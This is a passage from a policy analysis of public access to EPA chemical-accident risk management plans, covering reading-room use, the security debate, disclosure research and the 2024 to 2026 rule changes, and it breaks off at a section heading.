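Several commenters thought the federal rooms might cost more than they were worth, and some preferred that EPA pay local committees to do the work. The agencies replied that Congress had made the federal government responsible for distributing the information, and that forcing states and localities to do it might raise constitutional problems. They expected to keep costs down by using existing federal offices. They estimated that state and local agencies that chose to take part would spend a total of $2.4 million a year, and valued the public's time at $293,000 a year. The rule included no cost estimate for the federal rooms, so commenters could not check whether the rooms were worth the money.

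## How access worked in practice, 2000 to 2023

EPA and the Department of Justice opened 55 federal reading rooms, five more than the rule required. In 2006 about 15 of them accepted visitors without an appointment. By 2016 only the one at EPA's headquarters in Washington did.

Most of what is known about the use of the reading rooms comes from documents EPA wrote to comply with paperwork law. A federal agency that collects information from the public must periodically estimate how many hours this takes people, and signing in at a reading room counts as collecting information. EPA therefore estimated the number of visitors every few years and explained its reasoning in these documents, each titled *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*.

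| Year of estimate | Visits a year to federal rooms | Visits a year to state and local rooms | Address look-ups a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,720 | 2,000 | 1,245 |
| 2010 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 2016 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| 2022 | 10 | 5 | 322 |

### Estimates and recorded visits

The early estimates of visitor numbers are not reliable. In 2006 EPA wrote that about 1,720 people might visit the federal rooms "in the next three years", but then counted all 1,720 in each year. If the three-year figure was right, EPA should have expected fewer than 600 visitors a year. EPA also assumed 1,000 visitors a year to state rooms and another 1,000 to local ones, although the few agencies that offered access had told EPA that they got hardly any visitors.

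EPA revised its estimates as information came in. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (July 2006) still used an older figure of 15,840 hours a year for the public and state and local agencies together. In November 2006, EPA cut this to 9,595 hours, based partly on actual visits. Its *Information Collection Request Submitted to OMB for Review and Approval* (2013) lowered the total to 1,515 hours. EPA attributed the drop to fewer visitors.

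Recorded visits were much lower than the estimates. In 2022 EPA reported 227 visits in the three-year period before 2016, 76 from 2016 to 2018, and about 10 a year after that. The 227 visits average 76 a year, or between one and two for each of the 55 rooms. In April 2000 the agencies had assumed about 6,100 a year. EPA's 2016 estimate of 300 a year was still four times the recorded rate, even though EPA said it was relying on three years of information from the rooms.

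The rooms had few visitors even by the higher count, but the fall from 227 to 76 visits may be partly a mistake. One-third of 227 is about 76, so someone at EPA may have mistaken the yearly average for the next three-year total. In that case, the figure of 25 visits a year for 2016 to 2018 would also be wrong.

The count for 2019 to 2021 is also incomplete. It covers EPA's headquarters and seven of its ten regional offices, but none of the rooms run by the Department of Justice. The offices' replies add up to at least 37 visits over roughly three years, compared with the 30 that EPA used. Headquarters had 23 visits. The regional office responsible for Texas and Louisiana, which have some of the country's largest concentrations of chemical plants, had none. Headquarters received only 14 visits in fiscal year 2019, before the pandemic closed or restricted some rooms from 2020.

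PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* (2025), a summary of EPA's most recent notice, reports 385 respondents a year. That figure includes state and local agencies and people who looked up an address, not only reading-room visitors. In 2022, EPA expected members of the public to use the system 337 times a year, including only 15 visits to a room of any kind.

The address system was more popular than the rooms, but it also fell far short of the 20,000 users a year that the agencies had expected. It received 1,245 enquiries in 2004, when many plants had to update their plans. It received 349 in 2019, 295 in 2020 and 76 in 2021. EPA pointed out that the system was unavailable for two months in 2021. At the average rate of the previous two years, that would account for about 50 of the roughly 250 missing enquiries.

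### Who used the rooms

The visitors to headquarters were probably researchers, consultants, journalists or campaigners rather than typical residents. In the 23 visits, they requested information on 212 plants, an average of just over nine per visit, and EPA's staff said that people usually requested nine or ten. They spent two or three hours reading. Someone worried about one nearby tank would not need this much information. The monthly limit of ten plants evidently restricted these visitors.

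Visitors elsewhere asked for fewer plans. Staff in the mid-Atlantic region said that visitors typically asked for two to four. In the Rocky Mountain region, two visitors in 2021 each asked about one plant, and staff said that people were usually interested in a particular facility rather than an area. The limit made no difference to these readers, for whom having to make an appointment and travel to a federal building during working hours was a bigger obstacle.

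Supervising each visitor took a lot of staff time. At headquarters, an employee spent an hour or more arranging the visit and printing the plans, two or three hours watching the visitor, and half an hour shredding the pages. The total cost was still small because few people visited. EPA estimated in 2022 that the federal government would spend $1,045 a year on staff time to serve visitors and $2,873 a year to train one person at each of the 55 rooms for an hour. Together that is about $390 a visit, most of it for training that staff receive whether or not anyone visits their room. The estimate leaves out office space and equipment.

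More people may have learned what the plans contained than the few who visited the reading rooms, because one reporter who reads ten plans can inform a whole city. But residents who expected to look up their own plant rarely did so in a federal room.

### Local committees and other officials

The rule relied on local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) to make access easier, and EPA expected at least 1,000 of them to request the data. Nine did so in three years, according to EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to OMB for Review and Approval* (2006). The number rose to about 40 in a later three-year period, then fell back to nine for 2019 through 2021.

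In 2022 EPA's office for Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska reported that those states had no state or local reading rooms. EPA also contacted several state and local agencies that had received the chemical plant data, and none had recorded a visit. Local rooms did not have to keep records, so some visitors may have gone uncounted, but the agencies had given EPA much the same answer in 2006.

There were few local reading rooms, so the loophole that commenters had feared in 2000 did not matter much, and the rooms did little to help residents.

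State officials made more use of the data. In 2006 EPA reported 240 requests from states, although it called this a yearly average in one document and a three-year total in another. From 2019 to 2021 it mailed 330 discs of data to state and local agencies and registered 62 new users for online access. Most agencies told EPA in 2006 that they used the information for emergency planning and did not offer it to the public. The arrangement therefore worked better for sharing data among officials than for informing residents.

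### What EPA removed after September 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, EPA took the risk management plans off its website. The online versions already left out sections 2 to 5, and the 1999 Act did not require EPA to remove the rest.

OMB Watch, which had opposed the restrictions in 1999, kept a copy on RTK-Net, where anyone could still look up a plant's name, chemicals, accident history and executive summary. The removal therefore did little to stop an attacker who knew how to search the internet, but residents who looked only on EPA's website found much less than before.

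For more than twenty years, the official way to get these parts of the plans outside a reading room was to file a freedom-of-information request. EPA's 2024 web page *Is Risk Management Plan (RMP) data available to the public* still described that route alongside a new online tool. According to the page, people could also ask a plant for its plan, but the owner did not have to provide it.

In 2022 EPA attributed the fall in reading-room visits mainly to the availability of plans on RTK-Net. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the website did not have sections 2 to 5, the main reason to visit a reading room. Many executive summaries do describe the worst case, so some readers would have found what they needed online. But visits to state and local rooms had been rare from the start, and the availability of plans online cannot explain why so few committees asked for the data.

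### What researchers and campaigners produced

In a 1998 study described by the Congressional Research Service, before any plant had filed a plan, the U.S. Public Interest Research Group and the National Environmental Law Center calculated that more than 41 million Americans lived within range of a toxic cloud from a plant in their own zip code. The two groups had no OCA data, so their study shows that outsiders could estimate the national danger from other public sources.

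Once the plans existed, officials could release totals without naming plants. In March 2003 Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, used EPA's data to report that 123 plants each had more than a million people in their worst-case circles. The public learned something about the scale of the problem, but residents could not tell from the total whether one of the 123 plants was nearby.

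Academic researchers used the database in a similar way. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2003) combined accident histories and worst-case data. The paper came from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and one co-author worked for EPA. It found that larger plants, and plants with more hazardous chemicals on site, tended to have more accidents. A related 2004 paper by Elliott and colleagues found that such plants were more often in counties with larger Black populations, and that plants in those counties had more accidents than their size and chemicals would predict.

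None of these findings depended on publishing plant names, but a study without names cannot put pressure on a particular company.

For *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, surveyed facilities that had stopped using or reduced their most dangerous chemicals. It identified 284 facilities in 47 states that had switched to safer chemicals or processes or had moved, and estimated that at least 30 million people were no longer at risk from them. About half of the facilities that reported their costs had spent less than $100,000.

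The survey is good evidence that many plants could remove a hazard cheaply, but weaker evidence about why they did so. It covered only plants that had already changed, with no comparison group, and respondents cited regulation and security as well as their neighbours' safety. Many of the changes also came after September 2001, when fear of an attack was a motive, as at Blue Plains.

*Chemical Security 101* (2008), from the same think tank, listed the 101 most dangerous plants and estimated that 80 million people lived within range of at least one. The list was close to the national ranking that the FBI had wanted to prevent, but the 1999 Act did not stop a private group from publishing one. At ten plants a visit, someone who already knew which 101 plants to ask for could have read all their scenarios in 11 visits. Other sections of the plans, available on RTK-Net, would have helped them choose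 the plants.

*Who's in Danger?* (2014), by an alliance of environmental justice groups, covered 3,433 plants. It found that more than 134 million people lived in the plants' vulnerable zones, and that the residents closest to the plants were disproportionately Black, Latino and poor. Like the OCA's population figures, the total is not a forecast of casualties. One person would have needed almost 29 years to read a scenario for each plant under the monthly limit, so a project of this size needs many readers or additional sources.

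### Whether the government carried out the Act's other duties

Congress had meant the restrictions to come with research, a vulnerability study and a later review. The government's record on these was poor.

The Attorney General's interim report on chemical plant security was due in August 2000, but the Department of Justice did not deliver it until May 2002. The full report was due in August 2002, but Congress's audit office found in March 2003 that the department had still not completed it. When the interim report arrived, Congress was already considering new security laws without the findings on safer designs that Lautenberg had hoped for. The law it passed in 2006 allowed the Department of Homeland Security to regulate high-risk plants but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not settle whether plants should have to consider safer technology.

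The read-only database that EPA proposed in January 2001 probably never became a regular service. In its statements from 2006 to 2022, EPA described the reading rooms, the address system and the local agencies, but did not mention the database as a way for the public to see the scenarios. The same statements refer to a security notice for officials and "researchers", so EPA had at least prepared for researchers to receive the data. The statements include no estimate of how many did.

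The review of the rules was due by August 2006. EPA did not mention it in either of its two 2006 notices about the reading rooms. The restrictions continued whether or not the review took place, and the requirement for at least 50 rooms is still in the online federal code (eCFR, *Subpart B—Public Access*). A review that year would have had useful evidence, including how few committees had asked for the data.

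### West and Crosby

Two accidents in Texas show the harm that can result when people near a plant do not understand its chemicals. In both, the chemical responsible was outside the risk management programme, so publishing every OCA online would not have revealed the danger.

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser company in the town of West. About 20 minutes later, ammonium nitrate stored there exploded, killing 15 people, including 12 emergency responders. The company had filed a plan with EPA for another chemical, anhydrous ammonia. Ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list, so the plan did not have to include it.

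The 1986 right-to-know law covered the ammonium nitrate at West, Texas, and the company had reported holding up to 270 tons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that the firefighters had not been adequately prepared for an explosion. An inventory lists the chemicals on site, but a volunteer firefighter also needs to know how they behave in a fire and when to retreat. At West, information that officials could obtain was not turned into training and a plan. The disaster led EPA to revise its accident rules.

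At Crosby, the public could not easily get the inventory itself. In late August 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut power to a plant there owned by Arkema, a chemical company. The plant stored organic peroxides, which have to stay cold, and they began to decompose and burn after the refrigeration failed. Officials had evacuated more than 200 people living within a mile and a half. Twenty-one people sought medical treatment after exposure to the fumes.

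Organic peroxides were not on EPA's list either, so Arkema's plan covered other chemicals. During the emergency, the company at first refused to publish its full inventory, citing security. The 1986 law was supposed to let residents see inventories on request, but a 2014 ruling by the Texas attorney general had allowed state agencies to withhold them under a state homeland security law. The 1986 law and Texas law therefore governed the information missing at Crosby, and the 1999 Act did not apply to it.

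The two cases suggest that how to release a list is not always the most important dispute. EPA and the FBI argued for years about access to scenarios for 140 listed substances, but the scenarios never described the substances that endangered people in West and Crosby.

### Whether anyone misused the information

Investigators have not publicly linked any plot or attack on an American chemical plant to OCA information. The closest case to a deliberate release in these years may be West. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had set the fire there on purpose, but they did not announce any arrest. The plan on file with EPA did not cover ammonium nitrate, so it would not have helped an arsonist cause the explosion.

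Attackers had shown some interest in the chemical industry, but mostly through means other than the reading rooms. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI counted 353 known or suspected terrorist acts in the United States from 1980 to 2001, and only a few involved chemical facilities. One of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 was a chemical engineer who ordered ingredients on his employer's stationery. Chemical trade publications were also reportedly found in al-Qaeda hideouts. An employee with inside knowledge or a reader of trade magazines may not need a federal reading room.

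The lack of known attacks rules out some of the more alarming possibilities. Suppose the chance of an attack using the information had been one in ten each year. The probability of getting through the 23 years from 2001 to 2023 without one would then have been

0.9²³ ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percent. At one in a hundred it would have been 79 percent, and at one in a thousand 98 percent. So the record makes a yearly risk as high as one in ten unlikely, but can hardly distinguish between the two lower figures.

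It is also unclear why these years passed without attacks on chemical plants. The full database was never on EPA's website, so supporters of the restrictions can argue that limiting access prevented attacks. Opponents can argue that attackers were never interested. The record is also consistent with a third explanation, that better guards and smaller chemical stocks made the difference after 2001.

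The 2008 list of 101 plants and the material on RTK-Net were online for years, and no known attack followed. This is some evidence against the FBI's fear that a ranking would quickly lead to an attack. It is weaker evidence about the risk of publishing the complete database, which would have let an attacker search for less obvious and perhaps less well-guarded targets.

Reading-room records could not settle the question either, because staff kept the sign-in sheets for no more than three years. An investigator who arrested a suspect in 2012 could not have used them to check whether the suspect had read about a plant in 2005.

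## Research on whether public disclosure reduces risk

Publishing data about a chemical plant makes the plant safer only if a reporter, investor, worker or neighbour notices the data and puts pressure on the company. The company must then change something at the plant, and that change must reduce the harm.

Because any step can fail, publicity may have a large effect on the plants that get attention and a small effect overall. Suppose that all plants hold the same amount of a chemical, reporters write about one plant in ten, half of those plants respond, and each one that responds cuts its stock by 40 percent. The average cut across all plants is

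0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or 2 percent. A study limited to the plants in the newspapers, like EPA's comparison of seven criticised companies, would find an average cut of 20 percent.

Since 1995 economists have tested all of these steps, but mostly with data on pollution, drinking water and workplace safety rather than chemical disasters.

### Reporters and investors

In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied the first release of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), in June 1989, and found that print journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Companies in the inventory also had negative abnormal returns when the figures came out, meaning their shares performed worse than the movement of the whole market would have predicted. They lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day.

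*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day of the release later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is consistent with investors pushing managers to act. But investors may have sold the shares because they already expected these companies to spend heavily on cleaning up, in which case the sales did not cause the cuts.

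Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants in the inventory from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. In Campa's model, companies cut emissions in advance because they fear such coverage. The effect of the press is hard to isolate, because places with many newspapers also differ from other places in many other ways. If the finding is right, though, publishing the same data about every plant puts less pressure on a rural fertiliser depot, with few newspapers nearby, than on a city refinery.

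News coverage does not always increase the pressure from investors. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Returns*, examined chemical explosions around the world between 1990 and 2005. Serious accidents attract more coverage and also cost companies more, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute those losses to the coverage. Laguna partly addressed this by using the amount of other news that day, since an explosion gets less coverage on a busy news day, however serious it is. Among accidents of similar severity, extensive coverage reduced the fall in the share price. Detailed reporting may have reassured investors who feared something worse.

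### Why falling TRI figures are hard to interpret

Bui (2005) pointed out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that most research on the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) by then consisted of share-price studies. Whether disclosure had caused the fall in emissions was still an open question. The main obstacle to answering it is that nobody collected comparable national data before the inventory began. If emissions were already falling by 5 percent a year in the early 1980s, a similar fall in the 1990s would not be evidence that publicity reduced them, and nobody can check for such an earlier trend without the data.

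Reporting thresholds can also distort the data. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes, processes or uses more than a certain amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its emissions have fallen by 5 percent, but its reported emissions have fallen to zero because it no longer has to report. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used data from a Massachusetts programme to estimate how far such thresholds distort the conclusions people draw from right-to-know data.

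A waterworks must file a risk management plan with EPA if it holds more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a process. If it cuts that amount from 2,600 pounds to 2,400, it drops out of EPA's database and the national total of people at risk falls, although its neighbours are almost as exposed as before. A count of plants that have left the programme therefore includes both plants that removed a hazard and plants that only reduced it slightly.

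### Drinking water

Later researchers ran better tests by comparing organisations that had to disclose information with similar ones that did not, before and after the rule began. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent, though the Government Accountability Office was less optimistic about the yearly reports in 2011.

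These effects are big, but they come from one state, and large utilities may have fixed problems for other reasons, such as having more money and staff. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the analysis to the whole country. Requiring utilities to produce a report still seemed to reduce violations. Mailing the report or posting it online had an additional effect in some of the statistical models but not in others.

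Baker and colleagues also checked whether water systems had improved what the public could see and neglected the rest, a common side effect of published scores. They found no evidence of this. Nor did the systems' responses differ according to their customers' wealth or other demographic or political characteristics.

### Mine safety records that were already public

A study of mines comes closest to testing what a reading room does, because the facts stayed the same and only their prominence changed. The federal government already published each mine's safety record. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required some mine owners to repeat these records in their financial reports. The requirement applied to owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. *The real effects of mandated information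 on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. The study covered 151 registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

In a conference version of the paper, Christensen and colleagues reported that citations for safety violations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the owners accepted slower work in exchange for more safety. An early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, looked at share prices when companies disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face an immediate threat. The average company lost 0.39 percent of its value, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Investors could have found these orders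 elsewhere, but the price drop indicates that many had not.

The comparison between registered and unregistered mine owners is imperfect. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company. The disaster may have put more pressure on other listed owners than on private ones to improve safety, regardless of what they disclosed in their financial reports.

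The 1999 Act did the opposite of the Dodd-Frank rule by putting the OCA sections where hardly anyone would come across them. If moving public records into a document that investors already read can prevent a tenth of injuries, moving a plant's worst-case scenario from a website to a supervised reading room probably reduces safety. The size of that effect can't be estimated from the mine study, because many chemical plants, such as city waterworks, have no shareholders. The water study gives some reason to doubt that delivery matters so much, since mailing reports and posting them online had an uncertain effect beyond that of the basic report. But even the basic report was far easier to obtain than a plan in a reading room.

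### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In May 2009 the headquarters of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not make the cutoffs public. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used them to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a dangerous workplace. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a plant with $39,000 in penalties and one with $41,000 were probably about equally unsafe, but OSHA publicised only the second.

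In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that one press release reduced violations by 73 percent at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also became less common. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so a cheap way to influence the rest is valuable. The draft estimated that one press release had as much effect as at least 40 inspections, and the published paper raised the figure to 210. The estimate changed so much between versions that there is more reason to trust the direction of the effect than its size.

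The pressure seems to have come from workers. In the draft, employers improved only in areas where unions were strong, even if their own staff were not unionized. A worker with some bargaining power could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association noted in a summary of the research that weaker unions and the decline of local news could make press releases less effective.

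Fear of OSHA may also have contributed, since a manager who read that a neighbouring factory had paid $73,000 in penalties might have expected to be inspected next. This makes the study less useful for predicting the effect of worst-case scenarios, which describe lawfully held chemicals and carry no threat of a fine.

### Fracking and water quality

One study of hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, traces the effects of disclosure through to physical harm. Fracking uses high-pressure fluid to break rock and release oil and gas, and it produces large amounts of salty, polluted wastewater. From about 2010, individual states began to require operators to publish each new well's location and the chemicals in the fluid. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams from 2006 to 2019.

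These data avoid the two main problems with TRI. The measurements began before the disclosure rules, and they came from water monitoring stations, not from company reports. The states also adopted their rules in different years, so Bonetti and colleagues could compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each rule. If salt fell by 15 percent in the fracking areas and by 5 percent in the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of 10 percentage points.

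They tracked four salts typical of fracking wastewater and found that concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent, although the result for one of them, bromide, was not statistically reliable. An earlier version, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023), gave a range of 9 to 17 percent. Areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover, showed no significant fall. Salt levels usually jump three to six months after drilling starts on a well, when the most wastewater reaches the surface, and these jumps became 22 percent smaller. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement came from handling wastewater more carefully, with fewer spills and leaks.

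The researchers also looked for ways that disclosure might have improved water quality. After a state's disclosure rule took effect, local papers ran more stories about fracking and the environment, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells.

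The disclosures listed the chemicals that went into a well, but most of the pollution came from what operators did with the wastewater. Under scrutiny, operators improved their wastewater handling even though they did not have to report it. A chemical plant that has to publish its worst case might likewise improve its maintenance, even though maintenance does not affect the published figure.

The study also has the most direct evidence on whether a searchable database helps. Most operators filed their reports with the website FracFocus. The site changed three times to make its data easier to use, and salt levels in fracking areas fell further with each change. In 2015, after years of complaints from SkyTruth, an environmental group, FracFocus began to publish the whole collection as a machine-readable file. EPA had once planned to offer worst-case scenarios in much the same way. But drilling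 practices may have improved steadily over these years for other reasons, which would produce a similar pattern in salt levels.

Several doubts remain about the main result. States chose when to adopt disclosure rules, and the public anger that led to a rule might have made operators more careful even without one. Bonetti and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the timing was plausibly unrelated to other causes of cleaner water. Operators might also have learned better methods from each other's reports, but water improved about equally whether they had changed their fluids a little or a lot. The same researchers had earlier found salt levels well below toxic limits, so a fall of 9 to 14 percent does not necessarily mean that fewer people became ill.

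### What neighbours do with the information

House prices show whether people near a hazard know about it and mind it. A buyer who learns that a plant could harm people on a street will probably offer less for a house there. A fall in prices does not mean the plant has become safer, but it may give homeowners a reason to press for changes.

Early studies of routine emissions found that Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) data did not influence households, according to the economist Sanders. Sanders's own analysis of later additions to the inventory found that residents did revise their beliefs about pollution. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland studied the heavily polluting industries that had to join the inventory from 1998 and whose figures became public in 2000. Home prices within half a mile of the high emitters fell by about 8 percent, according to a review in *The External Costs of Industrial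 Chemical Accidents* (Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023).

The same review describes a 2015 study by Mastromonaco of companies that already operated in several California counties and had to start reporting in 2001. House prices within a mile of these companies fell by up to 11 percent. Mastromonaco concluded that buyers were reacting to the large amounts of a chemical a company kept, not to changes in its emissions. If so, the study is more relevant to worst-case scenarios than most research on TRI.

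Rare disasters are harder to keep in people's minds. In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Even the local fire chief had not known the pipeline was there. The government had made detailed pipeline maps hard to obtain after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public website for the maps shows one county at a time, does not allow downloads and locates a pipeline only to within 500 feet. In spring 2011 the pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, wrote to every household within 2,000 feet of one of its gas transmission pipelines.

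*Housing Market Capitalization of Pipeline Risk* (Herrnstadt and Sweeney, 2024) used California house sales from 1996 to 2012 to compare homes near pipelines with homes slightly farther away in the same neighbourhoods. Two studies from Taiwan also looked at new information about rare disasters. *Information shock of disaster and hazard* (Liao, Luo and Sun, 2022) examined the 2014 gas explosions in Kaohsiung and the later release of a pipeline map, and *The Effect of Risk Information on Housing Prices in Taiwan* (Cheng, Wang and Zhu, 2022) examined new information about earthquake-related risk.

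| What happened | Study | Prices of nearby homes |
|---|---|---|
| San Bruno explosion | Herrnstadt and Sweeney | Fell 2% within 600 feet of a pipeline in the San Francisco area, then recovered |
| Letters to households near pipelines | Herrnstadt and Sweeney | No visible change |
| Kaohsiung explosions and pipeline map | Liao and colleagues | 2.6% lower within 1.3 km after both events |
| Earthquake-related risk information | Cheng and colleagues | Fell in the areas at highest risk, but only for three months |
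| US chemical accidents with offsite effects | Guignet and colleagues (2023) | Fell 2–3% within 5.75 km for at least 15 years |

The letters in California resembled the answers from EPA's address system. Recipients learned that they lived within 2,000 feet of a pipeline, but not where it was or how far away. The letters went to owners, and it was unclear whether owners had to tell buyers, so the letters may have failed partly because they reached the wrong people. The effect of the explosion itself was not very robust either, since prices near pipelines fell by only about 1 percent across the company's whole territory, and this could have been chance.

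People who pay attention to a frightening risk may overestimate it. Herrnstadt and Sweeney calculated that buyers after the explosion, if fully informed, behaved as if the danger were about a hundred times greater than the accident record suggests. Gas transmission pipelines killed an average of 2.3 people a year nationwide. Publicity about worst cases could likewise push companies to spend money on reducing a frightening hazard instead of a less dramatic one that kills more people.

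Accidents at plants covered by the risk management programme had a more lasting effect. In their nationwide study, Guignet and colleagues estimated an average loss of $5,350 per home, or $39.5 billion in total, around the 661 plants that had an accident with offsite effects between 2004 and 2019. Accidents that harmed only people or property inside the plant had no clear effect on home prices. *The Property Value Impacts of Industrial Chemical Accidents* (Guignet, Jenkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of 209 accidents in Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, found the same pattern, with a larger fall of 5 to 7 percent after accidents that affected the community.

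If buyers had already understood the danger from these plants, they would have learned less from an accident, and prices would probably have fallen less. The persistent fall therefore suggests that many people first took the hazard seriously when they had to evacuate or stay indoors. It does not prove that a published worst case would have informed them sooner. People also learn from an accident that a release is more likely than they had thought, and the OCA contains no estimate of likelihood.

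### From yearly emissions to rare disasters

Guignet and colleagues (2023) warn that findings about the Toxics Release Inventory do not necessarily apply to accidents, because most emissions in the inventory are routine and intentional. A company that cuts its emissions can report a lower figure a year later, which its critics can check. A company that makes a rare accident less likely can't show its progress this way. Suppose a plant halves the yearly chance of a tank rupture from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Its chance of going ten years without a rupture rises from 99.0 to 99.5 percent, and neither its neighbours nor its managers can see the difference.

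If a plant's risk management plan is public, neighbours can see when the plant switches to a smaller tank. The plant reports the quantity in its largest vessel and can reduce it, much like its emissions. The evidence from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) therefore applies better to how much of a chemical a plant keeps than to how carefully it maintains its valves.

A plant can also lower its reported worst-case release without improving safety as much. If it replaces a tank holding 90,000 pounds of gas with two holding 45,000 pounds each, the reported release halves. The worst single failure is smaller, but the plant still stores the same total amount and now has two tanks that could leak. If it stores less gas instead, it may need more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto roads and railways.

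The mine and workplace studies measure mostly accidents that each hurt only a few workers. A company can prevent falls and crushed hands without making a tank less likely to burst. Fewer injuries are a benefit in themselves and may reflect better management, but they are weak evidence that a disaster has become less likely.

It is also difficult to detect an effect on the accidents that matter most to neighbours. Plants in the programme reported an average of 202 accidents a year from 2004 to 2019, and about a quarter of them affected the surrounding community. That is roughly 50 a year among some 12,000 plants. Suppose publicity prevented one in ten of these. With 15 years of data from before the change and 15 from after, a researcher would expect to count 750 accidents and then 675. The difference is 75, and the typical difference due to chance alone would be about

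√(750 + 675) ≈ 38.

Researchers usually want a difference to be about twice the chance variation before they treat it as real, so 30 years of data would barely be enough. Disasters on the scale of Bhopal are far too rare to study this way.

All of this research concerns the benefits of disclosure. Mine citations and a river's salt content are of little use to someone planning an attack, so the studies could not measure the risk the FBI feared, that disclosure would help attackers. Even a large benefit in these cases would not settle whether EPA should have put the OCA online.

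Academic research on the plans has mostly covered other topics, such as which plants had accidents and who lived near them. An early study reviewed by Guignet and colleagues (2023) found that companies with more debt relative to equity had more accidents. A later working paper, *Disproportionate Environmental Risks*, examines who lives near the plants. None of these studies compares accident rates with and without access to worst-case scenarios.

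Such a comparison would be hard, because most plants filed their plans at about the same time and Congress restricted the OCA sections for all of them within weeks. Researchers could compare the roughly 1,000 plants that released their own OCA without restriction with similar plants that did not, but the companies that volunteered may have been safer to begin with. If some states used their power under the 1999 Act to collect and publish the same data, researchers could make a better comparison between plants on either side of a state border, as Bonetti and colleagues compared areas before and after each state's fracking rule.

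## The online facility map of 2024, its removal and the 2026 proposal

EPA removed all risk management plans from its website after September 2001, including the sections that the 1999 Act had left public. In March 2024 it put most of those sections back online, with a map. The chemical industry objected on security grounds, and EPA took the website down after 13 months. In 2026 it proposed to restore the information without the map. The arguments resemble those of 1999, but they now concern plants' names, locations and chemicals instead of their worst-case scenarios.

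### Three rules on answering requests

In August 2013, less than four months after the explosion at West, Texas, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve safety at chemical plants. The EPA rule that followed in January 2017 required every plant in the risk management programme to give specified information about its chemical hazards to anyone who asked, within 45 days of the request. Plants had to advertise that this information was available on a website, on social media or by other public means. They also had to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

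The Trump administration took office a week later and tried to delay the rule. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018, but in December 2019 EPA repealed the duty to answer requests and kept only the public meeting. EPA had decided that the 2017 rule gave too little weight to security, because it would let anonymous users find otherwise scattered facts about a plant in one place. It based this judgment on the Department of Justice's April 2000 assessment.

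In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA brought the duty back, but a plant has to answer only people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of its fence. EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic substances are six miles or less. The plant must provide the information in more than one language and keep its record of requesters for five years, two years longer than reading rooms may keep their sign-in sheets.

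All 20,000 residents in the invented plant's five-mile circle could therefore ask for information. The paper mill in EPA's sample plan has a circle of 10.6 miles with about 157,000 residents. If they lived evenly spread, the share within six miles of the mill would be

6² ÷ 10.6² ≈ 0.32,

so about two-thirds of the people whom the worst case could reach would live too far away to ask.

No plant has yet had to answer a request under the 2024 rule. Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a guide to the changes by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

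### What the data tool showed

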